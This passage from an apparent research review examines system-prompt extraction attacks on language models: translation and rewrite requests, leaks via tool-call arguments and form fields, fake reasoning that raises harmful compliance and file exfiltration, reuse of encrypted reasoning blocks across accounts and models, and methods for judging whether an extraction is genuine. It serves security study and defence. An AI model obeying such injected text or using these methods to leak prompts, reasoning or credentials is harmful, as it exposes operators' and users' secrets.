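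The agent captured the code from 296 of the models, and from four more that came out after the catalog was fixed. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. Serpa and colleagues warn against using these counts to rank the languages, because French was tried first and each model left the queue once its code was captured. The table covers the 296 in roughly the order of the campaign.

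| Stage | Approach | Models captured |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared methods | Translating the instructions into French | 116 |
| Prepared methods | Rewriting them in simpler English | 67 |
| Prepared methods | Other English methods | 51 |
| Methods from the literature | English | 2 |
| Agent working alone | Translation, adaptation or paraphrase in other languages | 50 |
| Agent working alone | English methods | 9 |
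| Agent and researcher on the hardest models | English | 1 |

The French request extracted the code from 116 models, about a third of those that could reply in text. It failed on another 67, which then revealed the code when the agent asked for a rewrite in simpler English, so a change of language wasn't necessary for them. No one tried the English request on the first 116, so it is unknown how many of them would also have revealed the code that way.

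The French and English requests both treated the system prompt as a text to be reworked, just as the requests for YAML did. French cannot have succeeded by hiding the random code from a filter, because translation leaves the code unchanged and the experiment had no filter looking for it. The models themselves failed to keep the code confidential, even though their instructions explicitly ruled out translation. This is better evidence of a failure in c than the Bing Chat result, but it points to the task of reworking text at least as much as to the language.

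Some of the later successes are harder to explain this way. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 resisted the French translation and the prepared English methods, then revealed the code in response to a request involving another language. The language may have been the reason, but by the end of that stage the agent had also worked alone for about five and a half hours, trying new wordings as well as new languages, and models answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next. Without an equal number of fresh attempts in English, there is no way to know how much the language contributed.

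Changing the language or format did not work on the models left at the end. The agent captured nothing in 544 conversations involving other languages and local adaptations, or in 601 asking for code, settings or data formats. Fifty models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had not revealed their codes when the campaign closed. They may still be vulnerable to other methods. *Just Ask* (2026), which used an agent that combined and escalated its methods, reports extracting prompts from all 41 models it tried, although that set was smaller and older.

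A short prompt with a random code also differs from a product's instructions. A model may be more or less likely to reveal something labeled as a password than a rule about discounts. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction became less successful as prompts grew longer and more structured.

### Comparisons between languages

To test whether language itself weakens the instruction hierarchy, a study has to change the language and hold the rest fixed. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, did this for 13 models and six languages. They gave a model two conflicting instructions, for example a system prompt that required one output format and a user message that demanded another, and varied the language of each. Their measure compares the model's score with and without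 the conflict:

compliance = score with the conflicting instruction / score without it

A value of 100 per cent means that the conflicting instruction had no effect. With an English system prompt, average compliance depended on the language of the user's message as follows:

| Language of the user's instruction | Compliance with the English system prompt, per cent |
|---|---|
| English | 45.9 |
| Chinese | 46.7 |
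| Spanish | 47.6 |
| French | 49.3 |
| German | 49.9 |
| Hindi | 52.4 |

English was the most effective language for overriding the system prompt, and Hindi the least. Across all combinations, compliance with the system prompt was 3 points higher when the two instructions were in different languages, which is the opposite of the claimed effect. Of the 13 models, 12 showed at least some increase, and GPT-5's compliance stayed above 95 per cent in every language.

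Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps a model tell the two sources apart. A model may also follow instructions less readily in a language it handles less well. A Hindi instruction would then be easier to ignore, and u would be lower. Either way, the advantage depends on the model. Qwen3-30B, which its developers promote as strong in Chinese, had more trouble than usual overriding instructions in Chinese, and Mistral Small had the same trouble with German, Spanish and French. An attacker would do better to use a language the model is strong in than a rare one.

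None of the tasks tested prompt extraction. The closest was an access check, in which the system prompt told the model to grant access only to someone with the right code. For the six models with detailed results, the language of the lower-ranked instruction made less difference in this task. Compliance was 49.0 per cent when that instruction was in English, 50.6 per cent in Hindi and 45.2 per cent in Chinese.

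Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) supports the same conclusion, though its test was less controlled. The test used planted instructions meant to make Gemini 2.0 send out a user's passport number. Translating them into German, Spanish, French or Chinese made 74 per cent of them less successful, especially those that had worked best in English. Some of the weaker ones became more successful, most of all in Chinese. Some loss in translation is to be expected, because an automated search had selected the English wording for its success, and the test was not a systematic study of languages.

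The closest experiment with a low-resource language tested for leaks of personal data in documents, rather than of a hidden prompt. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built an assistant that answers questions by looking up English documents, and planted one invented piece of personal data in each of 100 documents. An output filter checked for the patterns of email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. These look much the same in any language, and the researchers recorded no leaks of them in any of five languages.

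The filter had no pattern for names and street addresses, which were in 40 of the documents. Li and colleagues asked for each in three ways and counted a document as leaked if any of them worked. Then they added a check meant to block suspicious requests before they reached the assistant. The figures are the percentages of the 40 documents that leaked.

| Language of the request | Output filter only | Output filter and request check |
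|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5 | 0 |
| German | 77.5 | 0 |
| Arabic | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 62.5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 42.5 | 17.5 |

When the output filter was the only defense, Swahili was the worst choice for an attacker, because the system found the right document less often and repeated its contents less faithfully. Swahili became the best choice once the request check was added, because the check blocked every English request but only 77 per cent of the Swahili ones. Switching to Swahili thus lowered both u and f, and which effect mattered more depended on the defenses.

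The 17.5 per cent represents seven documents, and one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, translated the requests, judged them and wrote the answers. Many of the translations were poor, so some Swahili requests may have passed the judge because they no longer sounded suspicious. When Li and colleagues replaced the judge with a Mistral model of similar size, it blocked all but two of the 1,500 requests. The weakness in Swahili may therefore be specific to the Qwen judge.

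None of these studies sends the same request for a system prompt to the same model in English and in a low-resource language, with equal numbers of attempts. Serpa and colleagues extracted the system prompts of nine models by asking for translations into languages other than French, including Irish, Basque and Mongolian. Those nine had already withstood the French request and the prepared English methods, but they received no matching English attempts at that stage. For Javanese and Tagalog, the studies lack even an unmatched result like this.

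## Tool formats, tool outputs and hidden reasoning

In most of the tests described so far, the hidden prompt appeared in a chat reply. Models that use tools also write text for other programs to read, and reasoning models write text that their providers withhold from users. Both kinds of text can contain hidden text even when the chat reply reveals none of it.

### How a tool call works

OpenAI's *function calling* guide divides a tool call into five steps. When a customer asks the lamp shop about the brass reading lamp, they go like this:

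1. The shop's software sends the model the conversation and the tool definition.
2. The model answers with a call, a short structured text that names the stock lookup and fills in the article number.
3. The shop's software reads the call and runs the lookup.
4. The software sends the model a second request, which repeats the first and adds the call and the tool output.
5. The model writes its reply to the customer, or another call if it needs more information.

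The system prompt is in the model's input whether it is writing a tool call or a chat reply, so the model can copy the prompt into either.

According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's instructions into one system prompt. A model that repeats its whole system prompt may therefore repeat the tool definitions too.

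If the shop's software accepts any text as an article number, the model can write anything there, including the discount rule. A filter that reads only chat replies will not notice:

| Text the model writes | Where it goes | Does the customer see it? | Does a chat filter check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | The provider, and sometimes the shop's software in encrypted form | No, or only a summary | No |
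| Argument of a tool call | The shop's software, then the tool | Only if the software displays it | No |
| Chat reply | The customer | Yes | Yes |

Each route therefore has its own f in the formula for prompt leaks, where f is the chance that a filter stops a leak. A filter that catches 98 per cent of leaks in chat replies but none in tool-call arguments protects the prompt only from people who can't read those arguments.

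### Leaks through arguments and form fields

The security company HiddenLayer found such a leak in tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software. Its researchers gave a simple addition tool extra arguments whose names referred to hidden text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled them in with text that included its complete system prompt and private conversation data, which the researchers then had sent to an outside server. Third parties can gain from a leak only if they have a way to receive the data, and the tool's supplier already has one.

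In a second round of tests, the researchers acted as ordinary users. They described an invented tool in a chat message, again with an argument for hidden text, and told the model to call it. The target was a test assistant for a fictional bank, with one real tool for checking balances and a system prompt that the researchers had written. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models wrote the system prompt into the invented tool's argument. GPT-4o and the Qwen models also included the definition of the balance tool.

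GPT-4o did not try to run the invented tool, and HiddenLayer believes OpenAI's servers block calls to tools the developer has not registered. The prompt still leaked, because the reply contained the call with the prompt inside it.

HiddenLayer reports the same result for the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps and for Cursor, a programming assistant, but gives no success rates. The bank's prompt did not tell the model to keep it secret, and the report does not compare the invented tool with a plain request for the prompt. The tests show that models will put a system prompt in an argument. It remains unknown whether the tool format can extract a prompt that a model would refuse to reveal in ordinary chat, although filling in an argument is a routine formatting job, much like writing the prompt out as YAML.

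A case in Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* gives better evidence that the route itself matters. The security company tested an assistant that helped administrators add users and search for devices. The model sorted each request into one of a few types and filled in the matching form, and the software then displayed a fixed message. The user never saw a sentence the model had written, so the system prompt could not leak through the chat.

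The testers got the prompt through the form instead. They asked the model to create a new user and put part of its instructions in the email field. The chat displayed its usual message about checking the details. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers collected the prompt in pieces. Other forms the model could fill in leaked as well.

Praetorian's testers had the model write the text in Base64. The clearer use of this was to fit several lines of text into a field made for one line. It might also have got the text past a content filter, but Praetorian doesn't report one. An encoding can therefore help an attacker for reasons unrelated to how well safety tuning covers it.

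Praetorian describes a single unnamed application and gives no success rate. The weakness is still clear, because the application didn't check that the email field contained a valid address. That check would have rejected the text regardless of how the model behaved.

### Why imitating a trusted format can work

Instructions planted in a web page and tools invented in a chat message have no official authority, and the chat template marks them as tool output or user text. Models sometimes obey them anyway, as if they came from someone more trusted, partly because an attacker can copy how trusted text looks.

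Yeung (2026) reports in *Inside the Prompt* that a typed copy of a marker gives an instruction more weight than it would have alone, but less than the real marker would. Markers borrowed from other models can have this effect, and so can made-up ones. The model receives a typed marker as ordinary tokens, because developers give the real special tokens numbers outside the ordinary vocabulary and convert the user's text separately. In GPT-4o, for instance, the real opening of a system message is three tokens long, and the typed imitation is 13.

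Many developers also divide their prompts with plain-text tags rather than special tokens, so an attacker who knows the tags can reproduce them exactly. When Yeung's colleagues at HiddenLayer tested Cursor, they learned which tags to use from its leaked system prompt, which made their prompt injection easier.

Yeung gives no measurements. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured a similar effect with imitated reasoning in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They wrote passages in the style of a model's hidden reasoning, each arguing that the model should comply, and added them to user messages or web pages. If models relied on the markers, they would treat such a passage as outside text and evaluate it on its merits.

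The tests covered OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. In the chat test, the models received 313 harmful requests. In the agent test, a model with access to a computer had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Test | Without fake reasoning | With fake reasoning |
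|---|---|---|
| Chat, gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4 | Over 80 |
| Chat, GPT-5 models | 0–4 | 17–52 |
| Agent, gpt-oss-20b | 26 | 56–70 |
| Agent, the other models | 0–2 | 56–70 |

The success of the fake reasoning depended much more on its style than on its argument. Passages with absurd arguments, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones. When another language model rewrote each passage to keep its argument but remove the typical phrasing of the target model's reasoning, average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Such a rewrite may change more than style, but the result for absurd arguments makes it unlikely that the original passages worked by being persuasive.

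Ye and colleagues then looked for the cause inside four open models. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. With these they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations which markers surrounded a token. As the wording was identical in every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. For a token t with activations h, it gives a score called CoTness, after "chain of thought":

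CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h)

In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 per cent. The score was 83 per cent without markers and 85 per cent when markers labeled the whole conversation as user text, so the markers barely changed it even when they contradicted the text's style. The same was true of other roles. In 200 real conversations, the probe still classified text written by users as user text, with scores of 76 to 88 per cent, after the researchers had relabeled it as tool output.

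The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 harmful requests with fake reasoning, either in its original style or rewritten, success rose from 9 per cent in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90 per cent in the highest. Ye and colleagues kept the command hidden in a web page the same and varied only the layout of the surrounding text or the source it named. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 to 70 per cent as the model represented the command more strongly as user text. Stating that the text came from the user was often enough to raise that score.

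These tests measured harmful answers and stolen files, so they do not give a rate for prompt extraction. They may explain older leaks, such as the one Marvin von Hagen got from Copilot Chat by claiming to be an OpenAI developer. The probes cover only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the explanation for GPT-5 is based only on its behavior.

Role confusion gives little reason to attack in a rare language. If models identify the source of a text partly by how it sounds, a message in Javanese should sound less like an English system prompt than a message in English does. This would fit Moon and colleagues' finding that models followed the system prompt slightly better when the conflicting instruction was in another language. Ye and colleagues did not vary the language, so the connection is a guess.

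They did find that the further a token was from the start of the input, the less the model represented it as system text. Inserting system markers did not change this. An instruction to keep the prompt secret might therefore have less effect near the end of a 27,000-word prompt than at the start.

### Hidden reasoning as a target

Leaked reasoning is more useful to a competitor than a leaked system prompt because it can be used to train another model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it works better when the output includes the steps as well as the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small Qwen model on GPT-5.4 mini's output. Trained on the answers alone, the Qwen model solved 68.4 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 76 per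 cent when the researchers added reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the answers and summaries. Genuine reasoning would presumably help at least as much.

Like the lamp shop's discount rule, a user's details or the result of a tool call can appear in the reasoning. For these reasons, the reasoning is probably a deployed model's most valuable hidden text, at least to the provider.

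Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that told Gemini to think in the main language of the user's message. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and Google regards the campaign as an attempt to make it output its full reasoning. Because the questions covered so many kinds of task, Google believes the attackers wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

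That is the closest real case to the claim about languages, but the attackers seem to have wanted reasoning in particular languages. Someone building a model that reasons in Korean, for example, needs examples of reasoning in Korean. Google does not name the languages, compare them with English, or suggest that Gemini protected its reasoning less well in other languages. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning, but it also makes the weaker claim that they "lowered the risk". No outside group has published a check of either claim.

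### How encrypted reasoning became readable

Many applications have to store a conversation's history and send it to the provider with each request. A reasoning model works better if it can continue from its earlier reasoning, so the application has to send that reasoning too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore give it to the application as an encrypted block, which the application returns unread. The provider then doesn't have to store the reasoning, which suits customers who don't want their data stored.

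In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reports that he could neither read nor alter these encrypted reasoning blocks. But OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an unaltered block when he moved it to another conversation, even one in a different account. He concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, a model in one account reasoned about a social security number, and a model in another account then gave that number in its answer without being asked for it.

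Green could not make much use of this, because when he had told the first model not to reveal something, the second mostly obeyed that instruction too.

Green had more success with the length of the reasoning. A user can get the model to reason briefly if a binary digit of a secret in its prompt is 0 and at length if it is 1. Even if the visible answer is the same in both cases, the user can infer the digit from the number of tokens, the size of the encrypted block or the waiting time. Green demonstrated this with a secret of his own, eight binary digits long, using ten trials for each digit. At that rate, extracting a prompt of 1,000 characters would take about 80,000 replies, so the method suits a short password better than a long system prompt.

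He reported both findings. OpenAI said his report was not reproducible. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation for developers.

A few weeks later, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks also worked across different models from the same provider. In July 2026, every Gemini model they tested accepted reasoning from every other. The GPT-5.6 models accepted reasoning from earlier generations. Claude models accepted reasoning from one another, except that only Claude Fable 5 could use reasoning from Fable 5.

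Strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 have extensive training against revealing their reasoning, and cheaper models from the same families have less. The researchers gave reasoning blocks from strong models to weaker ones and got the weaker ones to write out the contents. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in response to one fixed request, while GPT-5.6 Luna required several wordings and repeated attempts.

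They had no original text to compare the results with, but on 120 programming problems the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider had charged for, which makes large omissions or additions unlikely. They estimate that decoding 10,000 long pieces of reasoning with Haiku would cost about $720.

The flaw exposed other people's data too. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with programming assistants, and the logs contain encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. They used a language model to identify private data and counted 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks contained anything private, but those blocks were spread across 4.9 per cent of the sessions.

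Some of the personal data belonged to fictional people in benchmark tests, but real users' sessions also yielded 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other things. Of the 704 private items in those sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. A common cause was that a user asked the model to remove secrets before publication. The model listed the secrets in its reasoning, and the user, who could not read the reasoning block, published it along with the cleaned text.

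In one demonstration, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer to a question about car theft, but its reasoning described how thieves start certain car models. Developers often avoid training a model on the content of its reasoning, because such training might teach it to hide what it is doing from those who monitor it. They therefore deliberately apply less safety tuning to the reasoning than to the answer.

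In the other demonstration, the researchers got o4-mini to reason about an instruction to send presentations to an outside address, then placed the resulting reasoning block in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for a script to edit a slide, Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file. The text was in a genuine reasoning block, hidden from anyone reading the conversation, whereas the fake reasoning used by Ye and colleagues only sounded like the model's own.

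All the providers acknowledged the report. By August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their attacks, which they attribute to changes by the providers.

### The flaw and the proposed repairs

The encryption kept the text unreadable without the key and let the provider check that a block was genuine and unaltered. But it did not record which customer or conversation the block belonged to, so the provider could not tell when a block had come from somewhere else.

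Panfilov and colleagues propose adding that information to the part of the block that the provider checks. Their scheme uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. In simplified notation, each block after the first carries this value:

link = H(user, session, H(previous block, salt₂), salt₁)

The salts are extra values mixed into the fingerprint calculation. If the user, session or preceding block is different, as when someone moves the block to another account, the fingerprint changes and the provider rejects the block.

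No single repair covers every attack:

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning on the provider's servers | Copying the blocks at all | More storage and a more complex interface |
| Bind each block to its user | Reading other people's blocks | Attackers can still decode their own |
| Bind it to the session and the previous block | Moving a single block elsewhere | An attacker can replay a whole conversation in order |
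| Reject blocks from other models | Using a weaker sibling as decoder | Customers can't switch models and keep the reasoning |
| Retire the old keys | Reading blocks already published | Customers can't resume old sessions |
| Train every model to refuse to copy out reasoning | Easy compliance by weaker models | A determined attacker may still get past the refusal |

Binding a block to its user takes little effort and would have protected the people whose passwords were in public logs. It would not stop distillation, because a competitor decodes reasoning it has paid for in its own account. Tighter binding helps prevent this but interferes with legitimate uses, such as branching a conversation, shortening its history or moving it to a cheaper model. The researchers suggest keeping fingerprints of groups of blocks so that the provider can still check the remaining blocks after a customer shortens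 the history.

Even perfect binding can't fully protect the reasoning, because the provider has to decrypt it for the model that continues the conversation, and anyone who can get that model to repeat the text can read it. Panfilov and colleagues call these encrypted blocks "semi-hidden" and advise against relying on them to keep secrets.

### Safety tuning or system design

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if the model had never revealed or acted on anything it shouldn't, and then if the surrounding software had been better but the model had behaved the same.

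| Case | Would a perfectly obedient model have prevented it? | Would better software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool in a chat message | Yes | Partly, with a filter that also reads calls |
| System prompt in a form field | Yes | Largely, by checking what the field accepts |
| Fake reasoning in a message or web page | Only if it could also tell who wrote the text | Partly, by limiting what the model can do |
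| Length of the reasoning | Only if it refused to reason about the secret | Partly, by hiding token counts and response times |
| Encrypted block given to a sibling model | Yes, if every sibling was equally strict | Yes, by binding the block to its context |

The form field is mainly a design failure. The developers assumed the model might reveal too much, so they fixed the chat messages, but they left the form field unchecked. The length of the reasoning is a design problem that is harder to solve. A model can obey an order never to state a secret and still leak it through how long it reasons, and Green notes that a check before the model reasons may itself require reasoning.

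Training and software both failed against the invented tool, and it is unclear from HiddenLayer's tests which failure mattered more. A model strictly instructed to keep its prompt secret might have refused.

Extracting the contents of the encrypted blocks required both failures. The design flaw let an attacker send a block to a cheaper, weaker model from the same provider, and that model's weaker refusals let the contents out. This resembles the claim about languages such as Javanese, because the provider had trained the refusal well in one place and poorly in another, and the attacker moved the request to the second. The weaker model's lower ability gave little protection, since it only had to copy the reasoning, not understand it.

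Fake reasoning is the hardest case to attribute to a cause. The software had labelled the text correctly, so the attack didn't rely on a design error, and the models had learned to refuse the same requests when they came without fake reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that this training taught the models to recognise familiar attacks but not to tell reliably who wrote the text they were reading. If so, training on more refusals would stop only attacks that resemble the examples, and an attacker could switch to another style.

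## How to tell a real extraction from an invented one

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers had written the hidden text themselves, so they could compare the model's output with the original. Someone who gets instructions out of a commercial chatbot usually has no original to compare them with. The text may be the system prompt, a loose paraphrase of it or an invention, and these can look much the same.

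### Why a model invents instructions

If a user asks a language model for its instructions and its input contains none, the model may well produce a list of rules typical of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues, who extracted prompts with plain English requests, point out that models can write prompts about as well as people can. Polished, sensible text is therefore weak evidence that an operator wrote it.

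A reply can also combine text from the real prompt with text that wasn't in it. One hidden prompt in the study told the model to output a single letter depending on whether three statements were true. The extracted version added an instruction to write a program that reads the statements. In another case, GPT-4 returned the whole prompt, then included two sentences from the extraction request as if they were part of the prompt. The study counted both extractions as successes.

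Some models describe their instructions instead of copying them. The logs of *Just Ask*, whose AI agent reportedly extracted prompts from all 41 models it tried, include two such cases. Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a verbatim document. After 11 turns of questions, GPT-5.2-codex produced a template labelled as fictional. *Just Ask* counts both as extracted, although it gives no real prompt to compare the template with.

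A model may invent different answers in different languages. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of models that misidentify themselves, describes a case where Google's Gemini Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from China's Baidu, when asked in Chinese. If a chatbot gives one set of instructions in English and another in Javanese, the Javanese text may be a different invention.

### What translation adds

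A prompt extracted through another language usually goes through two translations. The model turns the English prompt into Portuguese, say, and a translation program turns the Portuguese back into English. Zhang and colleagues used Google Translate for the second step.

Their four versions of ChatGPT's short prompt all give the GPT-3.5 architecture, knowledge up to January 2022, and a current date of 1 November 2023, but the wording varies much more. The German version begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, the Portuguese one tells a user that they are talking to ChatGPT, and the Chinese one opens with a greeting. The Korean one is garbled and describes ChatGPT as "trained on OpenAI".

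Such changes matter more in a rule than in a description. In the Bing Chat text extracted through Finnish, a passage on harmful content begins "I don't like", where the original presumably had a prohibition. A reader could mistake a strict rule for a mild preference.

Differences that look like translation errors can also mean that the model invented the text. The Spanish and French versions of Bard's prompt include a promise to follow the user's instructions thoughtfully. The German version has a request for feedback instead, and the Dutch one adds that Bard can support its answers with sources. Zhang and colleagues considered these versions consistent, but the versions agree mainly that Bard is a Google model, still in development, that can write, translate and answer questions, all of which a model could say without a system prompt.

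They did not measure how much error translation adds to a prompt they already knew. Both steps would probably add more error for Javanese than for Spanish, because the models and the translation programs were trained on less Javanese.

### Four tests of authenticity

The available tests differ greatly in what they can establish. The strongest comes first.

| Test | What a pass establishes | Main weakness |
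|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a published or decompiled prompt | How much of the whole text is right | Few prompts are public, and the public version may be out of date |
| A planted marker string | The model copied something from its hidden text | Only the person who writes the prompt can plant one |
| Agreement between independent attempts | The replies have a common source | The source may be the model's training |
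| Plausibility | Very little | Models write plausible prompts on request |

Some operators publish their prompts, as xAI does for Grok. Others include them in software that customers install, and people can recover them by decompiling the program (turning it back into readable code). If the extracted text matches the known prompt, that is strong evidence that the extraction is real, but a model trained after the prompt became public could have learned it from the web.

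A marker is a random string that nobody could guess, like the 16-character codes that Serpa and colleagues used. Even if the code were all digits, a guess would have a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being right. A copied code proves that the model revealed something from its prompt, but any text around it could still be invented.

An outsider can't plant a marker in someone else's prompt, but a current date in the extracted text can provide similar evidence. ChatGPT's knowledge ended in January 2022, and a model has no clock. If the extracted text gives the date as 1 November 2023 and the test took place that day, the model almost certainly got the date from its input, so there was a hidden text and at least one line of it leaked.

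Tests can also disagree, as they did when Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in Spanish, French and Portuguese. The three texts, dated 13 March, agreed closely with one another but differed from a public version dated 4 March 2024. All three lacked the public version's three sentences about helping people express views Claude disagrees with, avoiding stereotypes, and handling controversial topics, and included a new sentence saying that Claude can't open links or videos.

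Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that the extraction was right and Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. The missing sentences alone don't show this, because a model that tends to skip sensitive subjects would leave the same gap in every language. The extra sentence is better evidence of an update, because the model would otherwise have had to invent it three times. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the extraction was more accurate than the published text they compared it with.

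### How much agreement is worth

People who extract prompts from commercial products mostly rely on agreement. Its value depends on how often inventions agree too. Let p be the chance that a text is genuine before anyone compares attempts, a the chance that attempts agree when it is genuine, and b the chance that they agree when it is invented. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance that it is genuine, given agreement = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

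Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5 and a is 0.9:

| How often inventions agree (b) | Chance that the text is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the last row, inventions agree as often as genuine texts do, so agreement doesn't help tell them apart. The result also depends on how likely the text was to be genuine before the comparison. If that chance was only 20 per cent, and inventions agree 40 per cent of the time, agreement raises it to just 36 per cent.

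The value of b depends on what the attempts agree about. Two invented prompts for the lamp shop would rarely both cap discounts at 10 per cent, but they would nearly always both include an instruction to be polite. The attempts are also less independent than they look, because they come from the same model, whose training could lead it to invent the same thing each time.

Zhang and colleagues had a way to learn from data what agreement is worth. They trained a smaller language model, DeBERTa, on 16,000 examples built from extractions whose true prompts they knew. In each example, DeBERTa received one extraction followed by the others for the same prompt, and learned to predict how much of the true prompt the first one contained. To reduce the effect of the order, they averaged its predictions over eight random arrangements. The average served as a confidence estimate:

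confidence in an extraction = average predicted share of the prompt it contains, given the other extractions

The attacker's final guess is the extraction with the highest confidence. Precision is the share of high-confidence guesses that match the prompt. It was above 90 per cent for every model in the main results except Alpaca, where it was 80 per cent.

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because most guesses were right anyway. For the largest Llama 2 model, 95 per cent of all guesses were right. The Alpaca results show more clearly what the estimate contributes, because only 68 per cent of guesses were right overall. A larger limitation is that every model tested had a prompt. DeBERTa learned to tell good copies from bad ones, but the researchers did not test it on a model without a prompt.

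### Forty-one models and a threshold of 0.7

That limitation matters for *Just Ask*, whose main result is a 100 per cent success rate. Its agent had up to 20 attempts on each model and could choose from 28 kinds of request, including translation, encoding, flattery and conversations that escalate over many turns.

The researchers didn't know the true prompts of most of these models, so they used agreement as the definition of success. They had an OpenAI model turn each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. They compared two lists by cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the meanings become closer. Each model's score was an average of two comparisons:

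consistency = (similarity of replies to the same kind of request + similarity of replies to different kinds) / 2

GPT-5.2-codex, for instance, scored 0.846 on the first comparison and 0.809 on the second, for an average consistency of 0.828. An extraction counted as successful if its consistency was at least 0.7. The lowest score was 0.715, so every model passed. The success rate would have been 73 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 46 per cent at 0.85.

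An example in the study suggests that even a high threshold might not help. In one reply, a model describes itself as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that declines harmful requests, and in another it says much the same in different words. The two replies have a similarity of 0.891, which the researchers take as a sign of successful extraction. But nearly any chatbot would describe itself this way, so b in the formula is high.

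The records also leave some doubt about how the researchers obtained the scores. According to the caption of the full results, they recorded the first comparison for two models and the second for 32, yet the table gives both for all 41. According to the log for MiniMax M2.1, there was a single attempt and it needed no further validation, but both scores require more than one reply.

It is also unclear whether most of the models had a system prompt at all. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, where the developer who sends the request normally supplies the system prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did when they used the same service. A provider could add its own instructions, and xAI apparently did, because Grok 4.1 Fast returned text with the same kind of policy tags as its published prompt. But 29 of the 41 models were open models or modified versions of them, which a host can run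 without any hidden instructions. *Just Ask* does not address the possibility that some models had no system prompt.

The content of the replies adds to the doubt. By the researchers' classification, only Grok gave actual prompt text. Another 29 per cent of the models gave detailed rules and priorities, and 68 per cent gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model with no system prompt could produce from its training.

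Eleven models, or 26.8 per cent, named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a rival with its model, so at least that part of the text probably didn't come from a prompt. The researchers blame training data that contained other chatbots' output. Most of the false claims in *STEMMA* (2026), which tests how consistently models identify themselves, also named well-known companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

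Replies from Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named DeepSeek, OpenAI or StepFun as its maker, depending on the kind of request. It still passed with a consistency of 0.770. Baidu's ERNIE passed with 0.746, though its replies named "OpenCore AI" as its maker. Two texts can evidently count as the same even when they differ on who made the model, the one fact that is easy to check.

The researchers offer four pieces of evidence that the prompts they extracted were not invented. The best is a comparison with Claude Code, a programming assistant that certainly has system prompts. The extracted instructions for its file-exploring assistant, including a strict ban on changing anything, had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled original. Grok's extracted text scored 0.89 against the published version. Both results show that the method can recover a genuine prompt where there is one,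 but they don't show that the other models had prompts.

Results for two other programming tools with known prompts were mixed. The extracted text's similarity to the true prompt was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

The researchers' third piece of evidence is that the texts have the structure of system prompts, such as priorities and lists of constraints, but a good invention would have it too. The fourth is a controlled experiment in which consistency correlated very strongly with similarity to the true prompt (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation). However, the researchers had built these prompts from the models' earlier descriptions of themselves, so a model could have come close to the "true" prompt by describing itself as it had before. Without an instruction to keep the prompt secret, the average similarity was 0.72, well below the 0.891 for the two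 generic replies.

The researchers had also planned to hide secrets such as access keys in the prompts, which would have worked as markers. They dropped the idea because the secrets "proved impractical to extract" and are rare in real prompts. That difficulty is hard to reconcile with the method's 100 per cent success rate, especially as Serpa and colleagues later extracted exact codes from about 300 models.

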